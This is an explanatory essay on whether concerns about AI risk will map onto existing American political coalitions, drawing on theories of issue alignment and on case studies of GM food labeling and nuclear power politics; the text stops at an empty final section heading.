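# How concerns about AI risk fit existing political coalitions on technology regulation

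## How a new issue becomes attached to a party

AI risk concerns are worries that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause large-scale harm, including the loss of human control over AI systems. They are mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People also worry that AI will take jobs, treat applicants unfairly, harm children or bring too many data centers to their county. Those are separate concerns, and a legislator can care a great deal about biased hiring software without thinking about loss of control.

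American parties came to AI without settled positions. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) describe frequent cooperation from 2017 to 2022, when members of both chambers of Congress founded AI caucuses and several state AI bills drew votes from both parties. They think that period is ending. But in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wrote in March 2026 that AI had still not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies.

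If AI does become part of an existing political conflict, there are two obvious candidates. One is the conflict between left and right, which in American economic policy is largely about how much to regulate business. Democrats tend to accept more regulation than Republicans do. If concerns about AI risk divide people the same way, Democrats, unions and consumer groups would call for safety rules, and Republicans and business associations would resist them.

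The other candidate is a dispute about the burden of proof. A coalition that calls itself pro-innovation wants new technology permitted unless someone shows harm. A precautionary coalition wants safety shown, or rules in place, before the technology spreads. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) traces the precautionary principle, as public policy, to a 1972 conference on the environment. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), the same dispute appears in the AI debate as a swing between the fear that regulation will stifle innovation and the fear that weak oversight will expose the public to catastrophe.

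The divide over whether to regulate AI before there is compelling evidence of harm need not follow party lines. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a mixed group who want such evidence before governments adopt demanding rules, though they don't all doubt the same harm. One member asked for policy based on evidence and not on "existential angst", while another, Jacob Helberg of a Stanford center on geopolitics and technology, thought the evidence of AI discrimination was too thin. A Republican who dislikes most business regulation could still take the precautionary side by wanting frontier models tested before release. If enough such people hold office and vote together, a left–right account of AI politics will be wrong.

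### Alignment, sorting and polarization

Issue alignment is how well one can predict a person's position on an issue from their party or their positions on other issues. For example, knowing that a voter is a Democrat helps one predict that she favors stricter gun control. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) use the term only for links between issues, and call the link between an issue and a party "issue partisanship". They found that Americans' positions on issues had become more consistent with their party, while the links between issues had stayed weak and roughly stable. So AI could become a party issue without voters' views on it becoming a good predictor of their views on nuclear power or genetically modified crops.

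Sorting is the process by which people who hold a view become concentrated in one party. Suppose 100 voters are evenly divided between two parties, and each party has 25 supporters and 25 opponents of requiring government licenses for frontier AI. If 15 supporters in the first party switch places with 15 opponents in the second, the first party has 10 supporters and 40 opponents, and the second has the reverse. Party now predicts opinion fairly well, even though the voters as a whole are still split 50 to 50 and nobody has become more extreme.

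Polarization means that people's opinions move further apart. For example, supporters of licensing might come to want a ban, while opponents move from wanting light rules to wanting none. This could happen within each party, even if supporters and opponents don't sort into different parties. Journalists and scholars often use "polarized" to describe both polarization and sorting, and a poll that reports only the distance between the parties cannot distinguish the two.

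Issue ownership is a party's reputation among voters for handling an issue better than its rival. Voters who disagree about a particular pollution rule may still expect the same party to do more about pollution. In law, preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress would preempt a state reporting law if it required one federal safety report from each frontier AI developer and barred states from demanding their own.

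### Leaders move and voters follow

*On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (Carmines and Stimson, 1986) is the classic account of how a specialist's concern becomes a party cause. Carmines and Stimson studied racial desegregation, using congressional roll-call votes from 1945 to 1980 and national election surveys. In their account, politicians take sides first. The public must then notice that the parties differ, which they call clarity. Next, people with strong views on the issue must come to like one party more and the other less. The two parties' ordinary supporters line up on opposite sides only after that.

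Congressional Republicans were more liberal than Democrats on race at the start of the period, but by the end Democrats were more liberal in every region. The shift began in the Senate in 1959, after liberal Democrats had replaced a number of racially liberal northern Republicans. Yet when a 1960 survey asked which party was more likely to secure fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, 55.9% saw no difference, 22.7% chose the Democrats and 21.3% chose the Republicans. Party supporters first showed signs of dividing the same way in 1963, four years after the Senate.

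The paper tests statistically whether the middle steps are needed. Once the model included voters' feelings toward the parties, neither clarity nor votes in Congress had a separate effect on the final alignment. Seeing a difference between the parties affected alignment only by changing how voters felt about them. By this reasoning, a party-line vote on AI is at most a beginning, since voters would still have to notice the split and care about it. Carmines and Stimson stress that most issues never get that far. Their evidence is one unusually charged issue and 15 surveys, with assumptions filling the years between, so there is no reason to expect the same four-year lag for AI.

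John Zaller argues in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that voters follow party leaders on unfamiliar subjects because most people lack the information to form an independent view. This leaves them open to an elite cue, a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure that tells supporters which position is theirs. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) repeats one of his examples, in which opinion among rank-and-file Republicans reversed markedly when President Nixon introduced wage and price controls in 1971.

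Gabriel Lenz found a similar sequence in election campaigns. Summarizing his book in YouGov's *Informed Voters Should See Psychiatrists* (2012), he wrote that voters' earlier policy views rarely lead them to change their vote. They usually pick a candidate for another reason, such as the state of the economy, and then adopt that candidate's positions. Trade is a recent example. Republicans had historically supported free trade, but their views shifted after Donald Trump campaigned on protectionism in 2016, as Cambridge Blog's *How Do Voters Form Their Political Preferences* (2023) recounts.

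Some scholars doubt that leaders always take sides before voters do. One, in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, described finding clusters of public opinion that appeared before politicians and media figures took consistently opposed positions. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, argues that from the 1970s to the 1990s leaders became distinct enough for voters with settled views to see which party matched them, rather than pulling voters to new positions. An ordinary poll cannot settle this, because alignment rises whether a Republican who fears AI drops the fear to match the party or keeps it and leaves the party. Researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly to learn which happened.

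### Organized groups bargain for a place

Bawn, Cohen and colleagues (2012) argue in *A Theory of Political Parties* that a party is a coalition of interest groups and activists, whom they call policy demanders, and that it acts mainly by nominating candidates. They treat both leaders and voters as secondary.

"A Theory of Political Parties" illustrates how parties form with a made-up country that has none. Shepherds want a tariff on imported wool and plan to elect one of their own. Teachers, who want new schools, clergy, who want to ban alcohol, and coffee growers, who want a highway, each decide that they would do better backing a joint candidate than running a rival. Each group trims its demand (the highway shrinks from four lanes to two), and their candidate campaigns on growth and defense. Later, saloon keepers angry at a ban on Sunday drinking win over the teachers and coffee growers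 and found a second party with them. After several elections, people come to see one set of demands as "conservative" and the other as "liberal", and assume that the demands in each set naturally belong together.

Groups can do this because voters monitor them so little. Bawn and colleagues define the "electoral blind spot" as the range of policies that voters treat as equally acceptable because they cannot tell them apart. In the 2000 presidential election, after a correction for guessing, 62% of voters knew that George W. Bush was more conservative than Al Gore, and only 47% knew which party had held the House. A party can give its groups what they want within this blind spot, which probably includes most technical questions about frontier AI.

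Bawn and colleagues also retell the history of civil rights, and their account conflicts with Carmines and Stimson's. Labor unions and liberal activists were pressing Democrats to support civil rights in the 1940s. In 1947, the Republican House Speaker Joe Martin said his party would not pass a fair-employment bill because its industrialist donors would stop contributing. If that chronology is right, the Senate's turn in 1959 came partway through the process, and the leaders whom Carmines and Stimson put first were responding to groups that had been at work for more than a decade.

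Karol (2023), in *How Does Party Position Change Happen?*, shows that this process is slow. A few politicians form ties with a new group, the group's presence encourages other politicians to court it, and their support draws more of its members into the party. Karol studies gay rights, which first reached Congress in a single bill in 1974. To separate the influence of groups from that of public opinion, he compared senators from the same state but different parties, who answer to the same general electorate. On the 0-to-100 scorecard of the Human Rights Campaign, the main lobby for gay rights, the median Democrat in these pairs scored 75 in 2003–2004 and the median Republican scored zero. By 2019–2020 the medians were 87 and zero. Sitting members also changed their positions, contrary to the common belief that a party's position changes only when new members replace old ones.

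In an earlier book, Karol distinguishes three situations. A group already in the party may change its mind, a new group may join, or leaders may experiment on a "groupless" issue, where no organized interest holds them to a position. AI risk could become attached to a party in any of these ways. A union or trade association might change its view, AI companies or safety advocates might join one party's coalition, or a president might take a position because no ally had yet objected.

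The group theory of parties is weakest at prediction. McCarty and Schickler (2018), in *On the Theory of Parties*, credit it with bringing groups back into the study of parties, but object that it neglects what officeholders and voters do for themselves and does little to predict which groups will ally. If groups A and B can beat C, then C can usually offer one of them a better deal, so many coalitions are possible. They add that the theory's best-known forecast, that party insiders settle presidential nominations before the primaries, failed for both Barack Obama and Donald Trump. Noel, a co-author of the theory, offers a partial answer in a study of political commentators. The sets of liberal and conservative opinions that pundits put together in the 1950s cut across the parties of the day, and the parties later changed to match. Writers who connect AI to other causes may therefore influence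 the parties before any lobby does.

### An issue inherits the divisions of its policy area

A third explanation is that a new issue becomes part of the existing conflicts in the policy subsystem where legislators place it. A policy subsystem is the set of actors, institutions and habits around one policy area, such as insurance or criminal justice. A bill about AI in insurance pricing, for example, enters a subsystem where insurers and consumer groups have long fought each other and have allies in each party.

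Jacobson and colleagues describe two Colorado bills on AI that divided the parties differently. In 2021 the legislature considered a bill on the use of AI and data in insurance. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or wanted drastic changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. It passed on a party-line vote. A year later the legislature passed a bill regulating facial recognition in schools and policing. Six academics spoke or wrote in favor, and only two witnesses testified against it. The bill won Republican votes, including some from vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

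The comparison is only suggestive, because the two bills also differed in their witnesses, in whether they affected private companies or public agencies, and in how their sponsors described the problem. Jacobson and colleagues count all of these, along with the policy area, as possible triggers of party conflict. They studied only bills that became law. The parties looked close on AI's general risks in their survey of state legislators, but they warn that early agreement can be shallow. Republicans may accept a notice requirement to avoid anything stronger, while Democrats may accept it as a first step.

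Because AI touches so many policy areas, advocates can partly choose which one an AI issue falls under. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". It resembles the older tactic of taking a cause to a friendlier court or committee, except that advocates choose how to define the problem. Someone drafting a frontier AI bill could present it as consumer protection, national security or scientific standards, and would face different opponents each time.

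The people who do this work over many years often form what the political scientist Paul Sabatier called an advocacy coalition, a group of officials, interest groups, experts and journalists who share policy beliefs and act together. Unlike a party, which covers every issue and wants to win elections, an advocacy coalition keeps to one policy area and can include members of both parties. These coalitions are still loose in a new policy area, which partly explains the unexpected alliances of the early years. Karol notes that once an issue turns partisan, a coalition's influence may depend on whether its party is in power.

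The three accounts can all be partly true of one issue, but they differ on where the first sign of attachment appears. For Carmines and Stimson, it appears in the behavior of presidents and in roll-call votes. For Bawn and colleagues, it appears earlier, in donations, endorsements and primaries. For Jacobson and colleagues, it appears in which committee gets the bill.

### The parallel-worlds experiments

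All of these explanations account after the fact for the sides the parties took. Macy and colleagues ran the same history several times to see how much of the result might be luck.

The researchers recruited 4,581 Americans online, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, for two experiments. In the simpler one, 2,271 participants were asked whether they agreed with 20 statements "that might become future controversies". Pretests had identified these as statements on which people had little existing opinion or party leaning. Topics included robot lawyers, licensed jurors, genetic information and a ban on cryptocurrencies. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of ten "worlds". In eight of them, a statement's color showed which party had so far been more likely to agree with it: blue for Democrats, red for Republicans and purple if they were level. Each answer updated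 the color for the next person in that world. In the other two, every statement was purple, and people answered without knowing what anyone else had said.

The measure of alignment is a subtraction:

alignment = share of Democrats who agree − share of Republicans who agree

A statement's alignment is the share of Democrats who agree with it minus the share of Republicans who do. It runs from −1 to +1, and the sign shows which party leans toward the statement. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said AI will threaten the future of humanity. The alignment is 0.60 − 0.53 = +0.07, a slight Democratic lean.

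Visible party leanings widened the gap between the parties. Regardless of direction, the average gap was 0.29 among strong party identifiers and 0.21 among weaker ones in the worlds with influence, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 in the worlds without. The researchers expected larger gaps, but more surprisingly, the direction of those gaps varied from world to world. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party that leaned toward the statement in one world leaned against it in at least one other. For example, Democrats favored a statement about genetic information in two worlds, and Republicans favored it in two others. Across all pairs of influence worlds, the party more likely to agree changed 49% of the time, about what chance would produce.

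The first people to respond to an issue predicted its later alignment better than its intrinsic appeal did. The alignment among the first ten people to see an issue correlated with the alignment of everyone after them at r = 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match. For intrinsic appeal, meaning the issue's alignment in the worlds without influence, the correlation was only 0.18. However, later in the paper Macy and colleagues give the correlation with intrinsic appeal in this same experiment as 0.43. Since 0.43 squared is 0.18, the lower figure may be a share of variance printed as a correlation. Early alignment is still the stronger predictor, though perhaps by a smaller margin than the first two figures suggest.

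Opinions on different issues also became correlated for no evident reason. In one world, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to think life would be better in 100 years (r = −0.23); in another, they were more likely to think so (r = 0.20). People in either world could have come up with a plausible explanation for the correlation they saw.

The second experiment, with 2,310 participants, used the same statements and the same ten-world layout but turned the task into a game. Players in the influence worlds first chose an explanation for their party's apparent leaning, then predicted which party would be more likely to agree, with a chance of winning $100. They gave their own opinion only after that. Macy and colleagues expected this to strengthen social influence, but it weakened it. Intrinsic appeal now predicted alignment better than the first ten movers did, at 0.69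 against 0.42. Apparently, once people considered why a statement might suit a party, the color on the screen mattered less. This result limits the claim that chance decides alignment to cases where other partisans influence people more than the issue itself does.

The design also leaves out most of politics. Participants never spoke to each other and saw no news coverage, movements or advertising. Nobody spent money, ran an organization, threatened a primary challenge or stood to lose a business. The early movers were ordinary people who came first by chance, but in real politics they are likely to be presidents, donors and lobbyists, who have reasons for the sides they take. Macy and colleagues point out that live discussion would probably have made social influence stronger. Organized interests could weaken it, since a company facing a costly safety rule does not choose its position from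 party cues. The researchers also chose issues with as little history as they could find, while an AI bill is tied to old arguments about regulation. The experiments make it believable that party supporters could have ended up on either side of AI risk, but they cannot show the same for lobbies.

### Tests of fit

The claim that AI "fits" an older coalition involves four things, each of which can be compared with earlier disputes over technology.

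| Test | Evidence of fit | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | The same lobbies, donors and experts take the sides they took before | Old opponents work together, or one industry splits |
| Voters | Party, or views on other technologies, predicts views on AI risk | Supporters of both parties give much the same answers |
| Arguments | Each side reuses its earlier case about cost, harm and the burden of proof | Speakers depart from their usual case, as when a critic of regulation asks for testing before release |
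| Votes | Legislators divide on AI bills as they divided on earlier ones | Members cross their usual lines in numbers |

All four tests apply both to the left–right divide and to the divide between pro-innovation and precautionary coalitions, and AI may pass on one and fail on the other. The tests can also give conflicting results, and votes are the most likely source of conflict. A lopsided roll call may look like agreement between the parties but come from a blocking coalition, whose members all oppose a proposal but want different alternatives. An ends-against-the-middle vote, in which the most liberal and most conservative members join against the center, counts against a left–right fit even if each end is repeating its long-standing arguments. A party-line vote is weak evidence of a left–right fit when leaders have pressed their members hard, unless lobbies and voters have divided the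 same way.

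## Genetically modified food

Scientists make a genetically modified (GM) crop by altering its DNA in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. According to *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (Bernauer, 2003), the first GM crops to trade in bulk were Roundup Ready soybeans, which tolerate a weedkiller, and Bt corn, which resists insects. They reached world markets in 1996. Americans have eaten them ever since, mostly in processed food. Many are uneasy about it, including nearly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

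### Public unease without a party divide

In Pew Research Center's *Americans, Politics and Science Issues*, 57% of US adults said GM food was generally unsafe to eat and 37% said it was safe. 67% said scientists did not have a clear understanding of how GM crops affect health. Neither result differed significantly between Republicans and Democrats, counting independents who lean toward each party, or between liberals and conservatives. Views differed more by sex and education. 47% of men but only 28% of women thought GM food was safe, and people with postgraduate degrees were the only education group in which a majority did. Food safety can still divide the parties. In the same survey, 39% of Republicans thought food grown with pesticides was safe, compared with 23% of Democrats.

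Pew asked a different question in May and June 2016. 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats said GM foods were worse for people's health, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *The GMO debate is hugely polarizing*. That is an alignment of +0.01, using the subtraction from the previous section. Only 16% of each party cared "a great deal" about the subject, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's something Americans disagree about* (2016). About half of all respondents saw no difference between GM and other foods, which suggests much less worry than the 57% who called GM foods unsafe when asked the other question. Pew Research Center notes that some observers had suspected opinions on GM food were "soft" and would shift with the wording. The overall level of worry does seem to depend on the question, but the party gap was close to zero both times.

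Dan Kahan of Yale studies cultural cognition, the tendency of people to adopt the beliefs about risk that are common in their groups. In a 2012 post for the Cultural Cognition Project, he described a survey from that September in which 800 Americans rated how serious various risks were on a scale from 0 to 7. GM food scored 4.3 on average, nuclear power 4.0 and global warming 3.9. Kahan warned against reading much into the averages and instead compared two groups. "Hierarchical individualists" are comfortable with social rank, dislike interference in markets and private choices, and tend to lean Republican. "Egalitarian communitarians" have the opposite outlook and tend to lean Democratic. Egalitarian communitarians rated global warming the most serious risk on the list, while hierarchical individualists took the opposite view. Both groups put GM food in the middle.

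Kahan argues that risks have no partisan meaning until people start treating a position on them as a sign of which side someone is on. In *Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Kahan argues that people form beliefs about risks both to learn what science knows and to express who they are. A rancher who calls climate change a grave danger may lose standing with his friends, but if he says he avoids GM corn, they learn very little about his politics.

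A study by Philip Fernbach and colleagues fits this account. The Psychologist reports that people's knowledge of GM food, and how much they thought they knew, predicted how extreme their views on it were, but neither predicted how extreme their views on climate change were. The researchers' explanation was that people take their view on a politicized issue from their group, so knowledge makes less difference.

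However, Kahan's data do not explain why nobody had managed to divide the two groups, and he thought their agreement was fragile. Three weeks before California voted on GM labels, he called the labeling campaign a calculated effort to give GM food the same antagonistic meanings as climate change and gun control, and he worried that such meanings would be very hard to remove. Yet the 2016 Pew survey, taken after almost four more years of campaigning, found no party gap.

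### From Proposition 37 to a federal law

In November 2012, California voters rejected Proposition 37, which would have required labels on GM food sold in the state's shops. By March 2016, voters in four states had considered mandatory labels and rejected them every time, according to IDFA's *National Biotech Labeling Standards Rejected by Senate Democrats*, a statement from the dairy industry's trade association. These defeats are surprising if most people thought GM food unsafe, but less so if few of them cared much about the issue. The industry also had money to spend. The labeling battle cost food and biotech companies hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a New York Times report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *G.M.O. Labeling Bill Gains House Approval* (2016).

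Campaigners did better in state legislatures. Connecticut and Maine passed labeling laws that would take effect only if neighboring states adopted similar ones, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Senate rejects voluntary GMO labeling bill 49 to 48*. Vermont's Act 120 had a fixed start date of July 1, 2016. It required labels on GM food and barred companies from describing such food as "natural".

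Vermont is a tiny market, but food companies generally sell the same package nationwide, so its GM labeling law meant they could print special boxes for Vermont, stop selling there or put the label on everything. Farmers feared that labels would stigmatize GM crops and lobbied against the law. Food manufacturers asked Congress to preempt it. Their main lobby, the Grocery Manufacturers Association, argued in a statement carried by Bake Magazine's *House passes G.M.O. labeling bill, sends to president* that "a patchwork of different state labeling laws" would be costly and confusing.

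The industry's first choice was a federal law that would override state labeling requirements and keep labels voluntary. Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate Agriculture Committee, brought such a bill to the floor in March 2016. It needed 60 votes to end debate and got 48. Only three Democrats supported it, two of them from the farm states of Indiana and North Dakota. Six Republicans opposed it, including the moderate Susan Collins of Maine and the libertarian Rand Paul of Kentucky. The Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, supported the bill but voted no so that he could bring it back later.

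Senators divided largely by party, as they usually do on business regulation. Pew's survey, which began eight weeks later, found no such division among voters. As Carmines and Stimson would expect, one party-line vote had not been enough to divide voters by party.

By the summer, the deadline was helping supporters of labeling. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. GMO food labeling bill passes Senate* (2016) reports that Vermont senator Bernie Sanders said major manufacturers had already begun labeling their products to comply with his state's law. On June 23, Roberts and the committee's senior Democrat, Debbie Stabenow, proposed a compromise that kept preemption but made disclosure mandatory. Senators put it into S. 764, a bill originally written to renew a marine research program. According to ProPublica's *S.764*, the Senate voted 65–32 to end debate on July 6 and passed the compromise the next day.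 The House passed it on July 14, and President Obama signed it on July 29.

| Vote in 2016 | Republicans | Democrats and independents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, March 16: end debate on preemption with voluntary labels | 45–7 | 3–42 | 48–49 |
| Senate, July 7: preemption with mandatory disclosure | 42–7 | 21–23 | 63–30 |
| House, July 14: the same compromise | 205–36 | 101–81 | 306–117 |

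Making disclosure mandatory gained 18 more Democratic votes in the Senate and lost very few Republican ones. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 123* shows that Democrats split 21–21 and both independents voted no. In the House, 81 Democrats and 36 Republicans voted no, according to Arnold & Porter's *Vermont GMO Labeling Law Preempted, Only Two Weeks After Going Into Effect* (2016). The yes votes can be counted from the names in the Congressional Record (2016).

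Members also had little guidance from their leaders. Nancy Pelosi, the top House Democrat, voted no, while her deputy, Steny Hoyer, changed his vote from no to yes before the count closed. Steve Scalise, the Republican whip, voted no, against most of his party. The opposition also included progressives such as Raúl Grijalva and libertarian Republicans such as Justin Amash and Thomas Massie. According to the Washington Policy Center's *Congress passed the GMO labeling bill* (2016), supporters of labeling objected to preemption and to the bill's vagueness, while supporters of voluntary labels objected to any mandate. The result somewhat resembled an ends-against-the-middle vote, although the opponents included party leaders such as Pelosi and Scalise. There were also too few opponents to block the bill.

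### What each side gained and gave up

Democrats obtained a national requirement to disclose GM ingredients, which Republicans and most of the industry had resisted. In return, Republicans obtained a choice for companies to disclose with a printed sentence, a symbol or a QR code, which shoppers scan with a phone to reach the information online. A QR code lets a company comply without showing the words "genetically engineered" to shoppers who are not looking for them, and people without a smartphone may get no information from it.

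The industry's biggest gain was the end of state labeling laws. Agri-Pulse's *Historic GMO labeling compromise clears Congress* (2016) called the result a "sweeping victory" for farm groups, food companies and biotech firms. The law also let small manufacturers disclose through a website or phone number and exempted restaurants and very small manufacturers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Labeling Genetically Engineered Foods* (2016) explains.

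Supporters of labeling lost Vermont's law when a federal law overrode it four weeks after it took effect, but the federal law was stricter in one respect. Vermont had exempted tens of thousands of processed foods, and Mintz's *Senate Passes Bill Requiring Labeling for Genetically Engineered Foods* (2016) notes that the federal bill had fewer exemptions. The bill still exempted foods whose main ingredient was meat, poultry or egg. Critics also thought its definition of bioengineering was too narrow, because it might exclude canola oil and high-fructose corn syrup, whose processing can remove the detectable GM material.

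In August 2026 a federal judge in California undid some of these concessions in a ruling on the regulations that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had written under the law. Companies will no longer be able to rely on a QR code alone, and foods made with highly refined ingredients, including many chips and sodas, will lose their exemption, according to *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling* (Zimmerman, 2026). Companies may follow the existing rule until January 1, 2028, and the USDA plans to write replacements, according to *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule* (Begley and Schultz, 2026). The ruling does not affect preemption, so the industry keeps the part of the bargain it wanted most. After a decade and a lawsuit, supporters of labeling get a stronger rule than they could win in Congress.

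### Why European rules became stricter

The United States and Western Europe had similar policies on biotechnology in the mid-1980s, but these began to diverge at the end of the decade. From 1990 the European Union adopted increasingly strict approval and labeling rules based on the precautionary principle. American agencies held that genetic engineering did not in itself make food less safe, and they approved most of what companies submitted. By 2002 American farmers could choose from more than 50 genetically modified (GM) crop varieties, while European shops had almost no labeled GM food because processors and retailers avoided GM ingredients rather than label them.

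Public opinion partly explains why Europe regulated GM food more strictly than the United States, but Bernauer and Meins (2003), in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market*, emphasize how organized groups used it. Europeans had more negative views of GM food and less trust in their regulators, which made it easier for environmental and consumer groups to mobilize supporters. Their campaigns split the industry because biotech firms wanted to sell GM seed, while supermarkets and food processors had brands to protect and were vulnerable to boycotts. Many supermarkets and processors came to support stricter rules. Europe's retail sector was also more concentrated than America's, so campaigners had fewer companies to persuade.

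In explaining Europe's restrictions, Bernauer gives more weight to the retailers and processors who changed sides. He rejects the view, common in Washington, that European farmers seeking protection from imports were to blame. In the United States, farmers, biotech firms and food companies stayed together. Their alliance came under strain, especially when American farmers began to lose export sales, but larger government subsidies eased the tension. The alliance was still largely intact when Congress voted in 2016. The position of the food companies mattered a great deal on both continents, and American companies never had to choose between their customers and the biotech industry as European supermarkets did.

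Political institutions widened the gap. EU countries share a single market but keep considerable power over health and environmental policy. When the more cautious governments tightened their rules, the others had to either accept stricter rules everywhere or let different national standards disrupt trade. They repeatedly accepted the stricter rules, which Bernauer calls "ratcheting up". In the United States, three federal agencies made most decisions and states had little room to act alone, an arrangement he calls "centralized laxity".

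The European rules have lasted. The EU allows farmers to grow only one GM corn, and only in Spain and Portugal, according to *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* (2026), a Breakthrough Institute report that favors looser rules. In June 2026, however, the EU adopted an easier route for gene-edited plants that breeders could have produced conventionally. Other gene-edited plants stay under the GM framework (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026). The easier route also excludes plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticide, the two traits that made GM crops successful in America.

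In 2003, Bernauer thought that if American rules became stricter, the most likely route was for some large states to require labels. Producers elsewhere would then adapt to keep selling there, and federal agencies might eventually follow. He was right that the pressure could come from a state, but one of the smallest was enough. He did not foresee that the affected companies would ask Congress for a weaker national rule before the stricter one could spread.

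Vermont had this influence without much help from either party. Voters had no partisan view of GM food, neither party had a reputation to defend on it, and the House Democratic leadership could not agree on how to vote. Congress acted because a deadline threatened companies with a cost they could avoid only through federal law. The companies needed Democratic votes to get that law, so they had to accept mandatory disclosure. AI companies seeking preemption of state AI laws are under the same pressure, but a state gains much less from it if Congress can preempt without offering a national requirement in return. The Senate nearly did this to Vermont's law in March 2016, but the bill could not get 60 votes.

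## Nuclear power

Americans in Kahan's 2012 survey rated nuclear power almost as serious a risk as GM food, but only nuclear power divides the parties. Leaders of both parties supported nuclear power in the 1950s, Democrats began to turn against it in the 1970s, and since about 2020 it has gained support in both parties. Politicians have come closer to agreement, but Republican and Democratic voters are about as far apart on new plants as they were in 2020.

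### How a closed subsystem broke up

Enthusiasm for nuclear power began almost as soon as the Second World War ended. In December 1945 the physicist Alvin Weinberg told a Senate committee that atomic power "can cure as well as kill". Newsweek listed atomic-powered airplanes, rockets and automobiles among the ideas being discussed, according to a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors today.

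From 1946 to 1977, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had exclusive jurisdiction over bills on civilian and military nuclear power. A member of Congress who worried about reactor safety but did not sit on the committee could do little about it. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the committee as the only permanent joint committee in modern times with legislative authority. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted and regulated nuclear power, according to an official history (Walker 1997).

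*Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) gives the best-known account of how this arrangement broke down. The two political scientists later expanded it into a book, which is summarized in *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011). They argue that a small group can control a policy as long as an institution keeps outsiders away from decisions and the public views the subject favorably. People associated nuclear power with cheap electricity, less imported oil, new jobs and cleaner air. After the initial enthusiasm, reporters and most politicians lost interest and left the details to companies, the AEC and a few congressional committees.

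That image began to change in the late 1960s, when environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised doubts about safety. Critics who failed to persuade the AEC took their case to other institutions, which Baumgartner and Jones call venues. In *Anti-Nuclear Protest in America*, Williams describes one wing of the movement that put moratoriums on state ballots and intervened in licensing hearings, and another that protested nonviolently at nuclear sites. Courts applied a new environmental law to licensing decisions the AEC had already made, and state and local governments used planning laws to delay plants. Each new venue brought critics publicity, which drew in more politicians.

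Baumgartner and Jones use the term "subsystem collapse" for changes that let groups unfriendly to an industry "intrude in the policy process in critical ways". They add that collapse can happen to different degrees. For nuclear power it was nearly complete. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, and Congress abolished the Joint Committee two years later.

*Studying Policy Dynamics*, by Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, names congressional hearings and the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of American magazines, as two of the sources the researchers used to trace changes in attention and tone over several decades. The number of articles measures press attention to nuclear power, and the balance of positive and negative articles measures tone. Hearings provide similar measures for Congress and show which committees were involved. By the 1970s, negative articles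 had begun to outnumber positive ones, more committees were taking an interest, and Congress was becoming more critical. In 1983, S. Robert Lichter and a co-author noted that hearings had multiplied and their tone had sharpened.

These measures show that coverage and policy changed together, but not why the coverage changed. Reporters may have been responding to real safety problems. Lichter's research center later studied seven major news outlets over 13 years and called their coverage unfair and predominantly negative, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Counting negative stories cannot establish whether the coverage was unfair, because that depends on how dangerous reactors were. Baumgartner and Jones tried to allow for this by collecting "reality checks", data on the underlying social or economic problem that each policy was meant to address.

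*The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), a book proposal, probably overstates how far the public had turned against nuclear power. It describes Americans as expecting electricity "too cheap to meter" in 1955 and being just as convinced two decades later that nuclear power was dangerous. But in 1971, 58% of Americans said they would accept a nuclear plant in their community, according to the Los Angeles Times. In early 1979, 53% still approved of building more plants, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America*. Critics needed access to courts, committees and licensing hearings more than a majority, and they had broken up the policy subsystem while most people still supported the technology.

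### Democrats turn against nuclear power

The Democratic Party did not at first oppose nuclear power. Its 1976 platform called for keeping dependence on it to the minimum necessary, but Democrats in office were more supportive. In late March 1979, President Jimmy Carter invited members of Congress to the White House to discuss how to encourage new plants. Less than 24 hours later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, as NZPA-Reuter's *Blow to Carter scheme* reported. Henry Jackson, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Energy Committee, said the accident "really hurts" the nuclear program. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader called the accident the beginning of the end of nuclear power in America. Time described that view as premature but said the industry was already beleaguered before the accident.

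In their 1980 platforms, Democrats promised to retire nuclear plants in an orderly way as alternatives became available, while Republicans wanted to build them faster. Three Mile Island explains some of the timing, but not why the two parties drew different lessons from it. Bawn and Karol's group theory of parties offers a plausible answer. Environmental groups were becoming part of the Democratic coalition in the 1970s, and they had been fighting nuclear plants for years before the accident. Carter, the party's leader, was still looking for ways to build more when the accident happened. This sequence fits the group theory better than the idea that leaders take sides first.

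The polls do not go back far enough to show when voters divided by party. Gallup first asked its question about support for nuclear energy in 1994, and *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025) reports that Democratic support has since risen above 50% only four times, most recently in 2012, and has never passed 54%. *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that Republicans were more supportive than Democrats every time Pew Research Center had asked since 2016.

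### Support rises, but the gap remains

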